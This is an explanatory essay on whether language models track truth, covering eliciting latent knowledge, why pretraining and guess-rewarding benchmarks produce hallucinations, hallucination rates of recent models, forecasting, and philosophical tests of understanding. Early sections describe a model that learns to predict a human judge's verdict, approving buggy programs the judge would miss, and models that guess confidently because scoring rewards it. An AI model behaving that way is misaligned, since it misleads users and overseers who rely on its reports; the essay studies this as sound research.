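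Philosophers have long asked a similar question about minds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. One answer is that it depends on what causes the state. For a model that has only read text, this favours interpreting a state as "what people would call true" rather than "true", because the model has only encountered people's statements. Another answer is that it depends on what the state helps the system do. For a model that writes working programs, this favours "true", since a program with a bug will fail even if everyone who reads it thinks it is correct.

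The difference matters when people are wrong, or when a model has noticed something that they haven't, but not for simple facts like the location of Paris. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. In 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that one natural approach to it can't be guaranteed to work.

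They first distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely, given what it has observed. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. With enough information and ability, a system's honest answers are also true, so rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train an honest system.

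Training a model to be truthful is difficult because someone has to decide which answers are true. Suppose a model learns to judge whether programs are correct, and an engineer labels 1,000 of them without a mistake. A model that reports its own view can get all 1,000 right, but so can a model that predicts what the engineer would conclude. Because both give the same answers, they get the same feedback, and training doesn't favor the honest one. Their answers differ only later, on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the bug, while the other approves the program because the engineer would have.

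Friedl and colleagues prove this in general. If the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable system over another may produce one that predicts the judge's verdict. If the judge's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the highest possible score will predict the judge's verdict, because an honest one would lose marks wherever the judge was wrong. Random mistakes do less damage, since no system can learn to predict them. Krestnikov found much the same contrast between scattered and consistent errors in training text.

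The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely. A real training method might happen to favour honest ones, perhaps because they are simpler. The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour, so developers could try to avoid it by using a model's internal activity as well, for example with probes. But people train most probes on statements whose truth they can already judge, so a probe could have the same fault as the model and match people's verdicts even where people are wrong.

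To tell the two readings apart, researchers need cases where they predict different results, such as popular misconceptions. A probe trained only on undisputed facts should reject a misconception if it follows truth, and accept it if it follows common opinion. Armstrong and colleagues' success on TruthfulQA suggests that the direction they found follows truth, but they found it using other TruthfulQA questions, so it may reflect how the test's correct answers are worded. The direction found using ordinary science questions would have been a fairer test, but it didn't work on TruthfulQA.

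Steering could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could shift a model's internal representation of a misconception towards "true", then ask the model for practical advice that depends on the claim and for a prediction of how the public would answer a survey about it. If the signal represents truth, the advice should change but the prediction should stay much the same. If it represents common opinion, the prediction should change.

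Developers could also test the engineer's case directly by training a model on programs that ordinary engineers label correctly, then giving it programs with bugs that those engineers miss but a better checker has found. A model that reports these bugs is not just predicting what the engineers would say. It might still be predicting what the better checker would say, and the test wouldn't work for bugs that no checker can find.

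## Do language models know where their knowledge ends?

A signal for truth doesn't help with a claim the model has learned nothing about. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Socrates found the same fault in a politician who thought he knew things he didn't.

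Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors have two causes. Pretraining produces them, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward models for guessing.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

The argument starts from a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Take a large set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Then make up a test. Half of it consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the corpus, and the other half consists of errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test through its probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as accepting the statement. Count anything lower as rejecting it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

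err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the chance that a statement the model produces is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors.
- δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the corpus that those statements make up.

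The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid statements separately. An error that the model accepts has a probability of more than 1/|E| in its output but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. When the model rejects valid statements, they can keep at most |V|/|E| of their corpus probability in total. δ covers whatever moves to statements the model accepts, and the rest goes to errors.

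Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people and knows nothing about the other 200. It has to name a date for everyone, so each question has one valid answer and 364 errors. For the 200 people it doesn't know, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date for them, including the right one. Those right dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The model's probabilities for the other 800 match the corpus, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%, which is nearly exact, since the model's actual error rate is 200 × 364/365 out of 1,000, or about 19.9%.

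Nobody knows how many birthdays a corpus leaves out, but a method from Alan Turing can estimate the chance that the next question will be about someone the corpus doesn't cover. The estimate is the share of birthday statements that appear exactly once. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to find more new ones. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

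The proof doesn't require the model to forget birthdays it saw only once. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that memorises every birthday in its corpus and guesses only for people it has never read about. Its error rate is still close to 20%.

The exact version of the result subtracts a further (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for chance variation, where *N* is the number of training examples, and holds with at least 99% probability. This term is half a percentage point for a billion examples but about 12 points for a million, so the guarantee is weak for small collections.

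All of this assumes that the corpus contains no errors. Verifying every document before training would not remove these mistakes, because they concern people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't give. Deleting doubtful documents could add to the mistakes by leaving more people out. Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when the corpus contains falsehoods.

### What the proof assumes

The birthday result applies to facts that follow no pattern, which nothing else in the corpus helps to predict. It also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the corpus mentions them. A model would do much better if its users mostly asked about Einstein, and worse if they asked about their neighbours.

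A sum such as 37 + 15 does follow a pattern, so this part of the argument doesn't apply to it. But a model can still make errors because it is too weak to learn a pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of language model that predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence beginning with "He", because both end in "out of". It has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" in the same way for both sentences, so it will be wrong at least half the time. Better models have removed errors like this one, but they can't remove errors about facts that are missing from the corpus.

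The proof also applies only to models whose δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training penalty. But a finished model's δ need not be small. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, and its δ would be close to 1 because documents seldom contain that reply. The bound would then permit an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular claim that all language models inevitably hallucinate.

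δ is described as a measure of miscalibration, but it only compares a model's output with its training text. A model that declines to guess departs from that text, yet its stated confidence can still be accurate.

Search helps in a different way, by supplying the missing fact. A model that finds the obituary online no longer has to guess the birthday. But some birthdays aren't online, and when the search fails, the model again has to either guess or answer "I don't know."

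### How grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer in such cases. Kalai and colleagues think the tests developers compete on discourage this. Of the ten popular tests they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses at all 40 and gets 10 right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the second model scores 70 and the first scores 60, even though the second also gave 30 false answers. Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right, even 1 in 365, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

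The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, then someone whose answer has a chance *p* of being right can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × t/(1 − t)

points for giving it. This is above zero only when *p*(1 − t) is greater than (1 − *p*)t, which simplifies to *p* > t. So answering pays only when confidence exceeds t. With t at 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 75% it costs 3, and at 90% it costs 9. In the example above, a one-point penalty leaves the cautious model on 60 and cuts the guesser to 40.

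Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions, since a person or a model can't sensibly decide when to guess without knowing the penalty for an error. They also want developers to change the popular tests instead of adding separate hallucination tests, which have attracted little attention.

The argument about incentives is good, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from grading. A developer can accept a lower place on some leaderboards and train a model to decline to answer, and Google seems to have come close to doing this.

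### Can models tell when they are guessing?

A penalty helps only if the model can estimate *p*. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as evidence that it often can. Asking a model about its own answers, or reading its internal activity, helped predict whether those answers were right. Other researchers asked related questions, or the same question several times, and looked for disagreement among the answers. The three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai are a clear sign of guessing. Agreement is less informative, because a model that learned a misprint would give the same wrong date every time.

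OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 suggest that post-training can damage this ability. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to its answers on multiple-choice questions matched how often those answers were right, but they matched less well afterwards.

Those models are now old. The fullest recent measurements concern what models do when they don't know something, which matters more to a user than whether a researcher could extract a good estimate from them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall with 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* sets out its "hallucination rate", which leaves aside the questions a model got right and takes the share of the remainder that it answered wrongly:

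wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The results for late 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's newer flagship guesses more readily than GPT-6 Astra did.

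A model that guesses less often doesn't necessarily know more. The table shows results per 100 questions for three models, with wrong answers calculated from the published figures. The last column applies the nine-point penalty that goes with a 90% threshold.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 9 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | about 29 |
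| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | about 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | about −90 |

Opus scores highest if wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon if each one loses a point, and Argon if each one loses nine. When Argon answers, it is right about 96% of the time, compared with about 79% for Opus, so a reliabilist would trust Argon's answers more even though Opus gets more questions right. The last column is a little unfair to Opus, which might decline to answer more often if the instructions announced a nine-point penalty.

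The hallucination rate has some weaknesses as a measure of self-knowledge. It counts every wrong answer as a failure to abstain, but a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood isn't guessing when it repeats it. A model could also score 0% by never answering anything. And a model that knows more has only the harder questions left, which may be difficult to recognise as hard.

A hallucination rate is also easy to confuse with other percentages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours, while Artificial Analysis found 50%. These figures needn't conflict, because they measure different things. If a model got 96 of 100 easy questions right, got two wrong and declined two, its overall error rate would be 2%, but its hallucination rate would be 50%, because it answered two of the four remaining questions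 wrongly.

Comparisons over time are difficult too, because Artificial Analysis removed the easier questions in October 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives hallucination rates on the older version of the test: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy of any model at the time. OpenAI's models have probably become less prone to guessing since then, though it is hard to say by how much.

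Scoring shows some sign of changing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it made much the same argument as Kalai and colleagues about tests without penalties. It now also includes the results in its main ranking of models, where accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%, though most of the ranking still comes from other tests. If a model answers 1,800 of the 3,000 questions correctly and declines the rest, one more correct answer would add 10/3,000 of a point to its total, and one more wrong answer would subtract 5/1,200, because the hallucination rate covers only the 1,200 questions it didn't get right. An extra answer would then raise the model's expected total only if it is more than about 56% likely to be right.

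### Asking the same questions every day

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, and they ask about things that change. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested how leading chatbots handle such questions by asking them the same 22 every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published that October, Full Fact reported that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics, such as support for asylum seekers. But some answers presented old information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

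TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of their errors. England's women won the European Championship in 2025, but when asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

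On 4 August, Gemini gave a wrong answer when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year. It started from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, which gives 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. Gemini had found current figures by searching, but it failed to detect that they didn't quite cover the period in the question.

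Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is the tone, because the answers sounded equally confident whether they were right, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. A person who asks only once can't see that the answer will be different tomorrow, whereas asking again on another day would have exposed the football error.

Twenty-two questions chosen by fact-checkers can't provide a general error rate, and they lean towards British public life. A much larger Open Data Institute study earlier in 2026 also found that models rarely abstained. It compared their answers to more than 22,000 artificially generated questions about British public services with official government information. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the chatbots tried to answer every question and rarely answered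 that they didn't know. The models named in the article, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, were small or already old, so the strongest current systems may do better.

### Forecasting what nobody can check yet

Forecasts test self-knowledge where memory can't directly supply the answer, because no document in the corpus contains the result of an event that hasn't happened. Nobody can verify a forecast when it is made, either. In a spring 2026 tournament, for example, one question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. A good forecaster has to work out both what is likely and how uncertain to be.

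The Brier score, a common measure of probability estimates, rewards stating uncertainty accurately. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Someone who claims to be certain it will happen can expect 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1², or 0.30, and someone who is too cautious and says 50% can expect 0.25.

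Even so, a score means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so it is only useful to compare forecasters who answered the same questions. The strongest human forecasters are "superforecasters", people with unusually good records. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on a test called ForecastBench in October 2025, while the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, has since published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

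Some of that success may come from prediction markets. For some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, which already combines the opinions of many traders. *The copier line* examined 527 forecasters on the test and found that 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore look like an expert without knowing anything about the subject or its own limits.

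Programs built on older models did less well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that ranks them against people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 23rd of 539 that autumn, and one built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026.

These rankings make the programs look better than they are, because most people who enter skip many of the questions. Among those who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, the programs placed below the middle each time, at 37th of 51, 23rd of 42 and 33rd of 54. Both models are well behind today's best, so current programs may do considerably better.

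The ForecastBench results are still fairly good evidence that AI systems can now put sensible probabilities on some claims that nobody can verify yet. But these systems may be more than a bare language model. Those in the Metaculus Cup, for example, also used a news service. Tournament questions are also about public events that get plenty of relevant reporting, unlike a private person's birthday.

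Systems built on language models may now match superforecasters at expressing uncertainty about the future, yet several leading models guess at half or more of the facts they don't know. One likely reason is that a forecasting program has to state a probability and loses points for a bad one, whereas a chatbot can give a date without indicating how sure it is. The systems and questions are too different for this comparison to prove that. A more direct test would be to ask one model for a probability with each answer to Artificial Analysis' questions and calculate its Brier score.

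## Is telling true from false a fair test of understanding?

Someone who regularly predicts a carmaker's deliveries well probably understands something about the car business. A language model might sort true claims from false ones without understanding them, however, and a system that understands a subject well might still get many answers wrong.

### Why truth looks like a good test

Philosophers often explain the meaning of a sentence by its truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which it would be true. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in 1921 that understanding a sentence means knowing what is the case if it is true, and Donald Davidson later built a theory of meaning on truth conditions. Someone who understands "The side gate is closed" can look at a gate they have never seen and tell whether the sentence is true of it.

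Knowing what would make a sentence true is different from knowing whether it is true. Any English speaker can understand "She was born on 4 May" without knowing when the woman was born. Someone who speaks no Hungarian can learn from a teacher that a Hungarian sentence is true without learning what it means. A good examiner would therefore describe several situations and ask which ones would make the sentence true.

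Understanding a whole subject requires grasping its connections well enough to handle new cases. Correctly sorting new claims into true and false is reasonable evidence of this. If half of 20 claims about gears are true, someone who guesses will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. An obvious explanation for a score that high is that the person understands gears.

### Right answers without understanding

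Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that we count a machine as intelligent if it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. People are easy to fool, which weakens this test. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block therefore considers a stricter version that has no human judge and defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to anything a questioner might type.

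Block then describes a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers listing every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would answer. The machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It always responds sensibly, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

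The argument's three premises are that such a machine is possible, that it would respond sensibly to anything, and that it has no intelligence. One objection is that nobody could build it. Block himself estimates that about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations are possible in an hour, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters, not its inner processes.

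Block's argument works well against a definition of understanding but less well against a test, because an examiner can draw questions from a set too large for a real system to store all the answers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. To look up every sum, a model with a trillion parameters would have to store about 80 million answers per parameter. If it correctly judges randomly chosen sums of this kind, it must be doing something other than looking up the answers.

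A system that can tell true statements from false ones might still be using a shortcut. Suppose a program checks only the last digit of each sum. It accepts every correct sum, and if the wrong answers are random, it rejects nine in ten of the incorrect ones. On a list with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sums, it would score 95% without being able to add. But it would also accept 37 + 15 = 62, and if every wrong answer ended in the right digit, its score would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

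John Searle aimed his argument at every program, whatever its methods. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English for matching them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back correct answers, so they think someone in the room understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his reasoning that he doesn't understand Chinese by running the program, and that a computer running it has nothing he lacks, so the computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running it either.

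The main objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls the systems reply, is that Searle is only part of the system. The whole system, including the rulebook and the symbols, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. The philosopher David Cole reverses the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. Cole understands English, but his neurons would find it hard to believe that together they understand it.

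Cole's example is a good reason not to rely on what Searle can notice from inside the room. It doesn't show that the room understands, but it leaves Searle's argument with much less support. His argument also applies to more than true-or-false tests. He assumes from the start that the room's answers are correct, so no test of them could change his mind. He seems to think understanding requires more than the ability to handle new questions, and his later writings connect it closely with consciousness.

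Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, by contrast, argued in 2020 that if a system is trained only on text, its lack of understanding will eventually show. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen anything on land. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It can manage small talk, but when the islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

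Bender and Koller argue that meaning links words to something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions, and that text contains only the words. They conclude that a system trained on text alone can't learn what the words mean. One can reply that text carries a lot of information about the world, because people write about it. The octopus in their thought experiment heard only two people, whereas a language model was trained on thousands of accounts of bears and could probably give decent advice to the islander facing one.

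Many current models also learn from pictures and from programs that run their code or check their proofs. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that connects words to something other than words, so their conclusion applies less clearly to these models. Still, their example suggests that it is useful to ask a model about a situation not described in its training text.

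### Understanding without right answers

In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones. A modern physicist can learn this theory and work out what it predicts when someone drops hot iron into water. A chemist who believed the theory would have made the same prediction, but would also have marked "Heat is a fluid" true. The two might understand the theory equally well, though the physicist understands heat better. A true-or-false test about heat therefore doesn't measure how well someone understands a theory of heat.

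The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that falsehoods can also help people understand the world itself. Her examples include the ideal gas law,

pV = nRT,

where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like this, yet the law helps to explain why squeezing air into half the space at the same temperature roughly doubles its pressure. A student who rejected the law as false, and so never used it, would understand gases less well than one who worked with it.

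One objection is that a student who really understands the ideal gas law also knows that it is an approximation that fails when a gas is very dense or close to turning liquid. The examiner can therefore keep truth as the standard by asking where the law works and where it fails. This seems right for the ideal gas law, but it would still be unfair to judge the student by whether they accept "Gas molecules take up no space" during a calculation.

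Someone can also understand bad sources well and still reach false conclusions. Suppose a historian receives expertly forged letters and birth records. She compares the dates, notices which letters answer which, and correctly works out what the records imply, but her conclusions are false because the family they describe never existed. A careless colleague with genuine records might get more facts right. To compare their understanding, an examiner would have to give them the same records and grade their interpretations.

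Some language models have been in the historian's position. Slocum and colleagues taught one a false baking temperature. It gave wrong answers, but it had worked out some of what the claim implied.

### Acknowledging a false belief

To understand people, a system has to keep what someone believes separate from what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). Its questions use true and false statements matched in wording. One task has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", and the answer is yes whether or not X is true.

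*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly acknowledged the user's belief 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10%.

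*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that the newer models tested (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later ones) correctly judged about 91% of both true and false statements. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) mentions OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 among the models tested. Both are now roughly two years old, so the scores don't describe today's best models.

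The tested models showed some understanding of what a false belief is. When a question was about someone else ("Mary believes that..."), the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if the belief was false. They seem to have tended to correct the person they were talking to. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain recommends first recognising what the speaker believes, then correcting it if necessary.

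*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested this explanation on ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. When a user stated a false belief with verbs such as "believe" or "think", the models acknowledged it 48.3% of the time. Telling the models not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. When their written reasoning mainly checked the claim, the models answered correctly for about 25% of the false beliefs, compared with about 76% when the reasoning did something else.

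The results also depended on wording. With "I vaguely remember that", the models did 50 percentage points worse on false claims than on true ones, but with "I seriously doubt that", they did 14 points better on the false claims. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can acknowledge beliefs but confuse the task with fact-checking.

This is probably right, but the correct answer on the test is always "Yes", so a program that printed "Yes" every time would score 100%. The instruction not to check facts might have made the models more likely to agree, as well as helping them interpret the question correctly. For future work, Nguyen and Salim suggest mixing in questions such as "I believe that X. Do I not believe that X?", which would help to separate these effects.

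A habit of correcting people can be a failure of understanding. A doctor who asks what a patient thinks is wrong, and then answers only with the correct diagnosis, may know what a belief is but has missed why the patient's belief matters. KaBLE's results are better evidence of this kind of failure than of a missing concept of belief.

### It is raining, but I don't believe it

Some sentences are odd to assert even though they could be true. The British philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it often rains without people knowing, but someone who asserts that it is raining normally presents themselves as believing it. A system that knew only what makes sentences true would have no reason to find this one odd.

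In October 2026, Zheng, Cao and colleagues, in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. They asked whether it made sense for someone to say, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models judged this less sensible than an ordinary sentence but more sensible than a contradiction, as people do. Rewording the sentence made little difference.

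The models also mostly recognised that the oddness depends on what Robin is doing. If a teacher asks her to read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add a comment, she can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it. Models were 53 percentage points more likely to accept the sentence in this setting when they reasoned first, and 40 points more likely when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. This pattern is better evidence of understanding than one correct answer about a famous sentence.

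Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models worked this out by thinking about Robin. Suppose she has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still can't believe it. In cases like this, most models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, and ruled out her saying "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when given that sentence and asked what might explain it, the same models accepted this situation as an answer. Such inconsistencies were more common when the models reasoned before answering.

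Haiku and the Qwen models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recalled a rule about the paradox instead of reasoning about the speaker. That fits the results, but written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reached its answer, and the rule was flexible enough to handle the worksheet. The researchers also didn't compare how people predict Robin's words with how they interpret them, and people might be inconsistent too. Larger models may behave differently.

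### What a fair test needs

These cases suggest several requirements for a fair test. In a row of gears where each drives the next, neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so if the first turns clockwise, so do the third and fifth.

| Requirement | What it guards against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New claims | Recalling a published answer | Choose the number of wheels and their teeth at random |
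| True and false claims matched for familiarity and wording | Preferring whatever sounds familiar | Use "The last wheel turns clockwise" for rows of five and six wheels |
| Truth that takes working out | Relying on one remembered association | Ask about the last of 11 wheels, two of which have swapped places |
| Use in other tasks | Knowing a rule only as the answer to a question | Design a row whose last wheel turns anticlockwise at half speed |
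| Reasons | Getting the right answer by a bad method | Explain why adding a wheel reverses the last one |
| Correction when the evidence changes | Repeating a fixed answer | Join the third and fourth wheels with a chain, so that both turn the same way, and ask again |

"The last wheel turns clockwise" is true of five wheels and false of six, so using that sentence for both set-ups makes the match exact. Using the same sentence also tests whether the system knows what would make it true. The examiner should give credit only when the system gets both versions right. A program that always answers "true" would then score zero, rather than the half marks it would get if each answer counted separately.

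New test items matter because a small change can reveal that a model has memorised the solution. In a typical false-belief task, one character hides something, another moves it, and the question is where the first character will look for it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that language models are sensitive to what the characters believe, but that earlier studies found this sensitivity broke down after minor changes to the story. It also notes that researchers disagree about what the task measures in a model.

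A system may also be better at judging an answer than producing one. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) gives the example of a question with a false assumption, such as asking when someone who never smoked stopped smoking. It is fairly easy to see that a reply correcting the assumption is good, but to write that reply, a system has to notice the mistake and decide to challenge it without any hint. Designing a row of wheels similarly requires more than judging a claim about one.

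A model's reasons need careful testing because it can recite an explanation it has read, as some models may have done with Moore's paradox. The examiner should ask the model to explain the particular case, then change a detail that the explanation depends on. A model that has explained why the directions alternate should be able to predict what the chain will do. It should also keep its answer when a user objects without evidence, since giving in would show only that it yields to pressure.

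Some test questions should ask what would follow from a false assumption, so that the physicist who knows about caloric gets credit for understanding the theory. Others should supply records and ask what they imply, so that forged records don't count against good reasoning. Block's argument also gives researchers reason to examine how a model reaches its answers internally. If a probe fails on claims that require several steps, as in the work of Poulis and colleagues, that is weak evidence that the model fails on them too.

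### Would people pass?

Many people would find a gear problem with 11 wheels difficult without a pencil, and most of those who passed would fail an equally strict test on contract law. Someone can understand gears to some degree, but it doesn't make sense to say that they pass or fail at understanding in general. Models should also be judged subject by subject, and either both people and models should be allowed paper or neither should.

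Comparisons of this kind can go wrong when the conditions favour people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined a claim that language models were worse than people at understanding simple sentences. The original study let people reread the sentences, and the new one added a condition that restricted rereading. It concluded that the original had overestimated people and underestimated models. People and models both had particular trouble with questions about actions that may be mutual, such as whether Tom kissed Anna if Anna kissed Tom. The updated version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), found that the models that shared this difficulty were the weaker ones.

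Whether people or models do better can also depend on which answers the test counts as correct. If a parent says "I'll give you £10 if you mow the lawn", most children conclude that they won't get the money otherwise, although the parent hasn't strictly said so. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people and 25 models on conditional sentences in four languages. People reliably went beyond the literal meaning when the context called for it, while models handled the logic well but were much less consistent about what the speaker was likely to mean. Scoring answers only by literal meaning would therefore favour the models, while scoring them by what people normally mean in conversation would favour the people.

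In mathematics, the best current models already meet much of this standard, since they have proved new results and given reasons that people can check. It is harder to compare how people and models respond to correction. Someone who learns about the chain today will probably remember it tomorrow, whereas a model with fixed parameters may need the correction again in the next conversation. But a person with severe memory loss can also understand a row of gears while looking at it and forget it by the next day.
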